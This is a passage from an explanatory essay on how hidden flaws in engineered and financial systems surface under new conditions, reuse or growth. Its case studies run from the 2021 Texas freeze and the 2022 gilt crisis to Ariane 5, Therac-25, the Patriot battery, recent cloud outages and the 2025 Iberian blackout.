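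According to FERC and NERC, the ratings may have left out wind and precipitation. Strong wind carries heat away from boiler walls and steam lines, so water in exposed pipes can freeze even while the plant is producing heat. This is a particular danger in the South, where many plants are not enclosed. Freezing rain adds ice to air filters and turbine blades. A unit rated for −12 °C in still, dry air might freeze at −5 °C in a wet gale. The ratings were a latent flaw that did no harm in ordinary winters, but in February 2021 grid operators were counting on capacity that did not exist.

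Poor upkeep could have produced the same pattern. A plant with an accurate rating will still freeze at temperatures above that rating if the insulation has come off its pipes, and 26 of the units in ERCOT's area had no winter preparation plan. The inquiry's figures do not separate the two explanations. They also do not show how many units ran without trouble in air colder than their rating, so they are not enough to judge how unreliable the ratings were in general.

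The 2021 freeze was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the grid in the region or beyond. Texas had also cut off power to customers during freezes in 1989 and 2011. After the 2011 freeze, federal investigators recommended designing new plants for the lowest temperature on record in the nearest city, with an allowance for wind. The recommendation was voluntary, and FERC and NERC saw little sign that owners had followed it. In 2021, they recommended making such requirements mandatory and having owners account for wind and precipitation in the temperature data they report.

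#### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

Texas has since made winter preparation compulsory for power plants and transmission facilities. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold and freezing rain to the state, but this time ERCOT declared no energy emergency and had no systemwide outages. In *Winter Storm Fern* (ERCOT, 2026), the operator credits mandatory weatherisation (at least 450 inspections were planned for the winter), larger reserves, earlier start-up of power stations, better use of batteries and extra fuel on site at some plants.

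The result is encouraging but a weak test of the repairs. ERCOT reports that demand was lower than forecast because clouds kept parts of the state slightly warmer than expected and many schools and businesses closed. Engineers can't learn where the plants' limits are from a storm that doesn't push them close to those limits. The old plants also got through most winters, so the flaw stayed hidden.

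ERCOT also changed several things at once. With larger reserves, the grid could have avoided blackouts during the storm even if many units had frozen, so the absence of blackouts does not show that weatherisation worked. A better test would compare how often inspected units froze in 2026 with how often the same units froze in 2021, at similar temperatures and wind speeds. ERCOT's three-page report gives neither temperatures nor a count of failed units.

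### The gilt crisis of September 2022

A regime shift can also be economic. In September 2022, yields on British government bonds (gilts) rose faster than ever before, and an arrangement meant to reduce pension schemes' risk began to destabilise the market. "It was not quite a Lehman moment. But it got close", said a senior London banker quoted at the start of *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023), a Bank of England staff paper.

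A defined-benefit pension scheme promises payments decades ahead, and if interest rates fall, it needs more money today to cover them. To protect themselves, schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold long-dated gilts because a gilt's price rises when its yield falls. Many of these funds borrowed to buy more gilts than their clients' money would pay for, so that the schemes could invest the rest of their assets elsewhere.

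Suppose a fund has £30 million from its clients and borrows £60 million to buy £90 million of gilts. Its leverage, the value of the gilts divided by the clients' stake, is 3. If yields jump and the gilts lose 20% of their value, they are worth £72 million. The debt is still £60 million, so the clients' stake falls to £12 million and the leverage doubles to 6. To return to 3 without new money, the fund must sell £36 million of gilts, half of its holding.

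In general, if prices fall by a fraction d, a fund with leverage L has to sell a fraction d × (L − 1) of its original holding to restore its leverage. Here that is 0.2 × 2, or 40% of the original £90 million. If d reaches 1/L, here a third, the clients lose their entire stake. A fund with no borrowing has L = 1 and does not have to sell. When many leveraged funds sell the same bonds at once, the price falls further, and each fund has to sell again.

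*Leverage and liquidity backstops* (BIS, 2022) reports that trading conditions for gilts began to worsen on 22 September, when the Bank of England announced a rise of half a percentage point in its interest rate. The next day, the government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Yields rose by over a percentage point in four days. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Bank Underground, 2023), an article on the Bank's staff blog, explains that the funds could ask pension schemes for more money or sell gilts to repay debt. Some could not raise the money quickly enough and had to sell gilts in a market with few buyers.

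On 28 September, the Bank of England began buying long-dated gilts under a programme of up to £65 billion. IFR's *LDI selling forces BoE to intervene in Gilt market* reports that the 30-year yield fell below 4%, after reaching 5.1% earlier that day. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, later told a parliamentary committee that LDI funds had sold £23 billion of gilts over about three weeks.

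Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) estimate in *What caused the LDI crisis?* that the funds' selling caused half of the fall in gilt prices, with fiscal policy likely responsible for the other half. If so, the outside shock was only about half as large as the one the funds had to withstand. In her speech *Risks from leverage*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England described the selling as an amplification mechanism. The Bank intervened to stop a spiral in which forced sales raised yields, which forced more sales.

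Most of the pension schemes invested in the funds were not running out of money. Breeden cited an estimate that defined-benefit schemes' liabilities had fallen by 36%, from £1,689 billion, between the end of 2021 and the end of September 2022, because higher interest rates make future payments cheaper to fund. But the schemes' wealth was not in the LDI funds, and it took time to move. Pinter and colleagues found that schemes with plenty of capital were slow to supply it because they kept assets in separate pots and had operational difficulties. Raising capital was hardest for pooled funds, in which many schemes invest together. These made up only 10–15% of the market, but some of the larger funds serving individual schemes were selling too.

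This suggests that the critical limit was how fast yields could rise. Many funds might have survived the same rise that overwhelmed them in four days if they had had a few weeks to transfer money. A test of how far yields could rise, but not how fast, would have missed this.

British banks faced the same jump in yields without similar trouble. Wilkins (2024) notes that their deposits stayed relatively stable both then and after several American banks failed in 2023. As with the two nuclear plants, the same change in conditions affected systems with different weaknesses, and only some failed.

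The crisis also falls partly into the scale and coupling class, since the amount of borrowing and the number of funds with similar positions determined how far the selling spread. Regime shift is the better label for the trigger because the rise in yields came from outside the funds. If the funds had been smaller and less alike, yields would have risen only about half as far, and it is less clear that the funds would have been in trouble.

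### What "beyond design basis" hides

The phrase "beyond design basis" makes a failure sound like bad luck. The conditions may have been a true surprise, but somebody may instead have set the limit badly. People may also misapply the phrase to a system that never met its stated limit.

The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was arguably a surprise. Before then, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off that coast. Several trains of waves also reached the plant almost in step and reinforced one another, which nobody had recognised as a possibility. At its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, the peaks did not coincide, and the tsunami was 9.1 m high, compared with 13.1 m at Daiichi.

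But the same Pacific belt had produced a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964. The IAEA concludes that TEPCO could have assumed a magnitude above 9 for the Japan Trench because the geology was similar. TEPCO had even based its design wave on the Chilean earthquake, but it used the tsunami's height after crossing the Pacific and did not consider what an earthquake of that size would do near Japan. On this evidence, TEPCO set the limit badly, even if many experts at the time would have chosen the same one.

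A low calculated probability doesn't justify calling an event a surprise, because the calculation may be wrong. In a trial analysis presented in 2006, TEPCO calculated the yearly chance of a tsunami over 10 m at the site as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, though it did not treat this as the real frequency. Suppose someone had accepted the figure of 1 in 100,000 but allowed a 1% chance that the method was wrong and the true figure was 1 in 1,000. Once such a tsunami had arrived, an error in the method would be about as likely an explanation as bad luck.

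In Texas, many generating units failed at temperatures they were rated to withstand. Investigators could discover this only by comparing the temperature at the time of each outage with the unit's rating. If they had looked only at how cold the storm was, they might have recommended a lower design temperature, which owners could have adopted on paper without protecting their plants any better. The gilt crisis is harder to classify. Yields rose at unprecedented speed, but a limit based on past movements would have left out the effect of the funds' own selling.

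A badly set limit needs regular reassessment, with temporary protection while experts debate the new figure. When a system falls short of its stated limit, the remedy is testing and inspection under realistic conditions. These measures help little against a true surprise, when the outcome depends on how the system behaves beyond its limit. After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, INPO (2012), observed that better performance had made operators very confident about the accidents they anticipated, and urged them to prepare for the unexpected as well.

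Such preparation helped at Fukushima Daiichi, where one generator kept working after the tsunami, although its survival was partly luck. TEPCO had added it at Unit 6 in the 1990s to help in severe accidents, and made it air-cooled because the seawater cooling system had no spare capacity. It stood above the basement in its own building, and enough of the switchgear it needed also stayed dry. It supplied power to Unit 6 throughout, and workers later ran a cable from it to Unit 5. Both reactors reached a safe, cold state nine days after the tsunami.

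## Old designs reused in new settings

Owners who reuse a design choose its new setting, whereas nobody chose the weather in Texas in February 2021. Owners could therefore test the design for the new setting first, but they often don't, because the design has already worked well for years somewhere else.

### Why a good record does not transfer

A long record without failures is evidence of reliability, and engineers can calculate how strong that evidence is. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 uses without failing, so after 30,000 failure-free uses engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates such figures. Showing that the rate is below q takes about 3/q failure-free uses for 95% confidence and 4.6/q for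 99%.

The calculation holds only if future uses come from the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "not merely similar; but identical". They give the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the normal function stops working. The maintainers leave this mode out of the operating records because it is not part of ordinary use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the old ones. Similarly, the pharmacy's nine years of correct labels were evidence only about doses below 1,000 mg.

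Companies make "proven-in-use" arguments when they want to move an existing product into a different environment, which is when its operating record is least reliable. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, cite a standard, EN 50129, that recommends a million hours of operation for the two most demanding safety levels, along with at least two years' experience, a safety analysis and detailed documentation. The standard does not explain the figures. By the 3/q rule, a million failure-free hours would show only that failures occur less than about three times per million hours, and only under the conditions in which the product was operated. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends the same reasoning to AI models, whose behaviour can change even when a request is only reworded.

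### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had no purpose during the flight.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position in space and its movements. The system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Before launch, the software aligns the system by working out which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. The results mean nothing after lift-off, but the software went on calculating them for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had specified this more than ten years earlier so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment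 that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", and the board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

One of the numbers in this calculation, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias became too large to convert. As a rough guide, if the bias had grown steadily at a fifth of the rate, an Ariane 4 would have taken about 150 seconds to reach the limit, but the calculation stopped after 40 seconds.

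The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The assumption happened to be right for Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, which removed the most obvious reason to check the assumption again.

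The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception (an error that interrupts the program). That makes sense if a component has broken, because the healthy backup can take over. But the backup had received the same data, made the same calculation and shut down about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. Nothing in either unit had broken, so this was a common-cause failure that identical units can't prevent. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

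The supplier tested the unit rigorously, exceeding Ariane 5's expected environmental requirements, but nobody ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models of both units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. In the earlier model, p was zero because no test included the condition that triggered the failure.

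### Therac-25, 1985–87

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a strong electron beam at a metal target, and a filter evened out the result. Electron treatment used a beam about one-hundredth as strong, spread by magnets. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

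*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine developed from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those models could work without their computers, which only added convenience, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL reused parts of the old software and used software for much of the protection the interlocks had provided.

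AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if none of those hours had a failure, by the 3/q rule they would show only that the software failed less often than about once every 900 hours.

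AECL installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads. These are the six known overdoses:

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Unknown |
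| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer; minor disability after surgery | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died five months later | Fast editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL re-created the fault | Died three weeks later | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | Counter reset to zero |

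In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the correction, while another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software did not compare the two settings, and the screen displayed "beam ready". AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that it depended on typing speed.

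The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, Borger found that certain ways of editing a prescription caused this. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine, because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on and so masked the flaw. The blown fuses were signs of the flaw, but nobody connected them with the software until after the accidents on the Therac-25.

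Reuse doesn't explain the timing of the first accident at Tyler, which came after the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years. The error appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had grown faster with practice. Use feedback seems to have been a second trigger, on a machine that had already lost its protection.

The inherited error also accounts for only two of the six overdoses. The 1987 overdose in Yakima involved a one-byte counter, which can hold no number above 255 and so returned to zero on every 256th pass. When the counter was at zero, the software skipped any further check of the turntable. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which errors caused the other three overdoses.

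The missing hardware better explains the series of overdoses, since an independent interlock can stop the beam whichever software error turns it on. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the hardware and software changes the company had planned after the Tyler overdoses, but not yet installed, would have prevented the 1987 overdose. This claim is plausible, although AECL had made some poor safety claims before, including that one repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The changes included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985, but AECL agreed to add one only after the sixth overdose.

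### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, attributes the failure to a timekeeping error that grew for as long as the system stayed on.

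The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 go on forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers were 24 bits long and held only the first 23 digits after the point. The rest of the calculation is short:

- The stored value was smaller than 0.1 by about 0.0000000954, or roughly one part in a million.
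- In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.343 seconds, about a third of a second.
- A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, so it covers about 575 m in that time.

GAO gives the shift as 687 m, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Either shift was far more than the system could tolerate. After the radar first detects a missile, the system predicts where it will appear next and looks only inside that area, the "range gate". Israeli crews found from data recorded on their own Patriots that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses the target at a shift of 50%. Because the error grows in proportion to time, that would happen after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

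The Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would move every few hours to avoid detection, and restarting the system reset its clock to zero. After four hours, the clock would be wrong by 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at that top speed flies about 9 m in that time. In GAO's table, the system loses a Scud when the error in its predicted position is 137 m. In the Gulf, the army placed the batteries in permanent positions and left them switched on.

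In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel points out a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time of day. If both clock readings are wrong by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than 2 mm. According to Skeel, programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but not everywhere the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole error of a third of a second remained.

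Skeel doesn't name his source, but his account, unlike GAO's, explains why an error in the total running time would affect tracking. If he is right, the cancellation had masked the rounding error until a partial repair made for the new setting exposed it. The error would still have stayed small in short deployments.

The army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February, but the correction did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. A message on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose targets, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out how long that was. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds, but it might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts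 about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The case for reuse

Reluctance to alter software that works is often sensible, because new code contains new mistakes. These three disasters therefore don't show that engineers should start afresh each time. They also don't show how often reuse goes wrong, because nobody investigates reused parts that cause no trouble.

Under the international standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this is too strict. They argue that small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat weaker, evidence. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, likewise combines an older system's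 record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement.

Nancy Leveson is much more sceptical of reuse. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she writes that overconfidence in it is "still rampant" and that nothing justifies the belief that reused software is safer. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. In their 1993 study, Leveson and Turner suggest that rewriting software to get a clean and simple design may often be safer.

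The two positions are closer than they sound, because Salako and colleagues require assessors to quantify their doubt that the new setting is no worse than the old. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses in its old setting, and assessors are 95% sure the new setting is no worse. If they assume the worst for the remaining 5%, that the system always fails in the new setting, the chance of failure on the first use there is about 5%. Another ten years of perfect service in the old setting would barely change this estimate, but one realistic trial in the new setting would change it a great deal, because a system that always fails there would fail the trial.

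By this standard, the owners should have given the old records little weight in all three cases. They had the information to see that the new settings were harder. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4, the Therac-25 had fewer hardware interlocks than its predecessors, and the Patriot operated from fixed positions against faster targets than it was designed for.

They would have had to recheck different things, though. For Ariane 5, engineers needed to recalculate the range of each variable for the new trajectory and ask whether each function still had a purpose. Checking ranges would have found nothing wrong with the Therac-25, because operators entered much the same prescriptions as on the Therac-20. AECL needed to list everything that the old interlocks prevented, then test whether the software could prevent it alone. A rehearsal of the Patriot against a simulated Scud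 would probably have gone well if the crew had switched the system on shortly before. Only a test as long as the new deployments would have revealed the problem, and the army did run an endurance test afterwards.

The Ariane board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, so that a new user could compare them with the new conditions. This would have exposed the mismatch on Ariane 5, but designers can declare only the limits they know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to rule out any dependence on satellite navigation signals in a piece of software, and who assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

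## Growth in scale and tighter coupling

Growth can expose latent failures in a system even if it stays in the same place. When people blame a failure on "scale", they may mean that a count has passed a limit set when the system was smaller, that the system's parts have become so closely linked that one failure spreads to the rest, or that many identical copies have failed at once. These problems need different remedies. For example, raising a limit doesn't stop a failure from spreading.

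### Counts that pass a fixed limit

Comair, a regional airline based in Cincinnati and owned by Delta, scheduled its 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants with a program called TRACK, which it had used since 1986. The program could process only 32,000 crew transactions a month. *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (Mead, 2005), a report by the US transport department's inspector general, states that neither Comair nor the program's supplier knew of this limit. From January to November 2004, Comair averaged about 25,800 transactions a month and never exceeded 30,000.

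A severe ice storm hit Cincinnati on 22 December. Over three days, Comair cancelled or delayed 91% of its flights, and rescheduling the crews added about 6,200 transactions. At about 10 p.m. on Christmas Eve, just as the airline was starting to recover, the transaction count reached 32,000 and the crew-scheduling program shut down. Comair could also schedule crews on paper, and had saved seven flights that way during a power cut in January, but it had 1,100 flights due on Christmas Day and cancelled them all. The program was working again that night, but crews and aircraft were in the wrong cities, and full service did not resume until 29 December.

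Comair's size made it vulnerable to the storm, which determined only when the failure occurred. Seven other carriers used the same version of TRACK, and the supplier said none was close to the limit. One of them, Horizon Air, had 57% fewer departures than Comair that December. If transactions rise in proportion to departures, Horizon would have had about 11,000 in an average month, and another 6,200 would have brought it to just over half the limit.

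Comair's transaction count might have reached the limit even without the storm. Subtracting the 6,200 storm changes from 32,000 leaves 25,800 transactions by 21 December, as many as in an average full month. At that pace, the count would have reached the limit around 26 December. This is only a rough projection, because an airline may enter much of its schedule at the start of the month.

In the earlier model of testing and use, every use has the same small chance of failing. With a fixed limit, however, the 20,000th transaction of the month is safe and the 32,000th shuts the program down. TRACK's eighteen years of service were therefore no evidence that it could handle a busier month.

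In November 2020, growth alone triggered an outage of Amazon Kinesis, a service for processing streams of data. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that each server receiving customers' requests kept a thread (a separate strand of work in the operating system) for every other such server, so each new server increased the thread count on all the others. Adding servers is a common remedy for overload, but adding a few here pushed every server in the fleet past the operating system's thread limit at about the same time. Kinesis took 17 hours to return to normal after the first alarms, partly because engineers could restart only a few hundred of the many thousands of servers per hour. AWS's first repair was to switch to fewer, larger servers.

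An alarm on the count would have warned both companies, and both added one afterwards. Such an alarm helps less if the count jumps. Cloudflare, which relays and protects website traffic, had software that told automated visitors from people using a list of traits, or "features". The
list was limited to 200 features and held about 60. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates and took it past 200, which crashed the software that routed customers' traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

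### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory about links between parts began with a paper he wrote on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he expanded into his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He found that most accidents in risky systems began with one major, preventable failure, but a substantial minority came from two or more small failures that interacted in ways nobody expected. He called the latter "system accidents" or "normal accidents" because he thought they were built into certain kinds of system, however rarely they happened.

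Such systems have two properties. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand at the time. Its opposite is a linear system, such as a production line, where a stoppage affects the next station and everyone can see why. The second is tight coupling, where parts are linked so closely that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to pause, improvise or find a substitute. Perrow combined the two properties in a two-by-two grid, with examples such as these:

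| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Perrow considered accidents inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled because these systems need opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds interactions.

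The theory's terms are hard to measure. Turner and Pidgeon, quoted in *Barry Turner*, found complexity and coupling "difficult to use analytically" and thought the two were probably not fully independent. Perrow placed industries on the grid by judgement, so another analyst could place them differently. He later wrote that the vast majority of disasters have organisational causes and only a few are system accidents.

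A simple model measures coupling by r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) failures in total. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail. Slightly closer links can therefore turn a minor fault into a major one, even if every part is as reliable as before. However, r is difficult to estimate before a cascade happens, and it can change within minutes.

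### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure much like those in Perrow's theory. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. In the Northern Virginia region, a component called the Planner regularly produced new plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that losing one would do no harm.

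Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. Late on 19 October 2025, this check failed to protect DynamoDB:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one.
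4. The second Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, deleted that plan because it was many generations out of date.
5. Since the deleted plan was the one in force, DynamoDB was left with no addresses at all, and none of the Enactors could apply another plan.

AWS calls the flaw a "latent race condition", meaning that the outcome depended on the order in which two processes acted. The race required more than one Enactor, so the spare copies that protected DynamoDB from one kind of failure made this one possible.

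Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, must keep renewing a lease on each of its physical servers, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, leases expired across the region. When it returned, the management software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Like the overloads that Huang and colleagues studied, the collapse continued after its trigger had gone. Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting some of the management servers.

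New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automated health checks failed some machines only because their settings had not arrived, which took working equipment out of service. The results kept alternating between pass and fail, which overloaded the checking system and caused more capacity to be removed. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.

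Coupling explains how far this failure spread and how long it lasted, but not why it happened that night. AWS doesn't explain the first Enactor's delay or mention any growth that made it more likely. The company had already tested how EC2 performed at large scale, and after the failure it began building tests of lease recovery.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

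Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering useful energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage.

Spain had left little margin between the highest voltage it permitted and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Elsewhere in Europe, the limit for this part of the grid was 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. In the half hour before the collapse, power had twice begun to oscillate across the grid. Operators stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.

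Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
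| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Many of Spain's renewable plants ran at a "fixed power factor", absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Suppose such plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they generate. If they cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb 100 fewer units, even when the voltage is already too high. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing altogether. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and brought other plants closer to disconnecting, so r in the cascade model had risen above 1.

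The loop between gas and electricity in Texas developed over days, whereas this one took 22 seconds from the first major disconnection to the loss of step with Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. Coils that absorb reactive power could have helped, but operators had to connect them by hand, and only about 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32.

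#### The role of renewables

Euronews (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem and found that the way renewables were set up contributed to it. Several large conventional plants also fell short, meeting their target for reactive power less than 75% of the time, and they faced no financial penalty. Some critics blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency, but the panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

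Renewable plants were technically able to help. The American electricity research institute EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required them to have voltage control but had not used it. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, the Spanish grid operator had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

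The growth of solar power seems to have exposed a latent flaw in the Iberian grid, a rule that let renewable plants ignore voltage. The rule would have mattered much less when these plants supplied only a small share of the power. EPRI points out that local solar power also leaves the 400 kV lines very lightly loaded, which raises their voltage. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. His view is fair to the technology but understates the effect of its growth. The panel did not identify a share at which the rule became dangerous.

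According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, missing data also prevented the panel from determining why most of the wind and solar plants in the later disconnections had tripped, though the panel found a link to overvoltage protection. Some plants elsewhere had protection set to disconnect them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed.

The blackout also shows a problem with Perrow's categories. He classed power grids as linear, yet this one failed through several interacting weaknesses in a way that Europe had not seen before. He may have misjudged power grids, or they may have become more complex since 1984, but nobody can tell which without a way to measure complexity.

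### Identical copies that fail together

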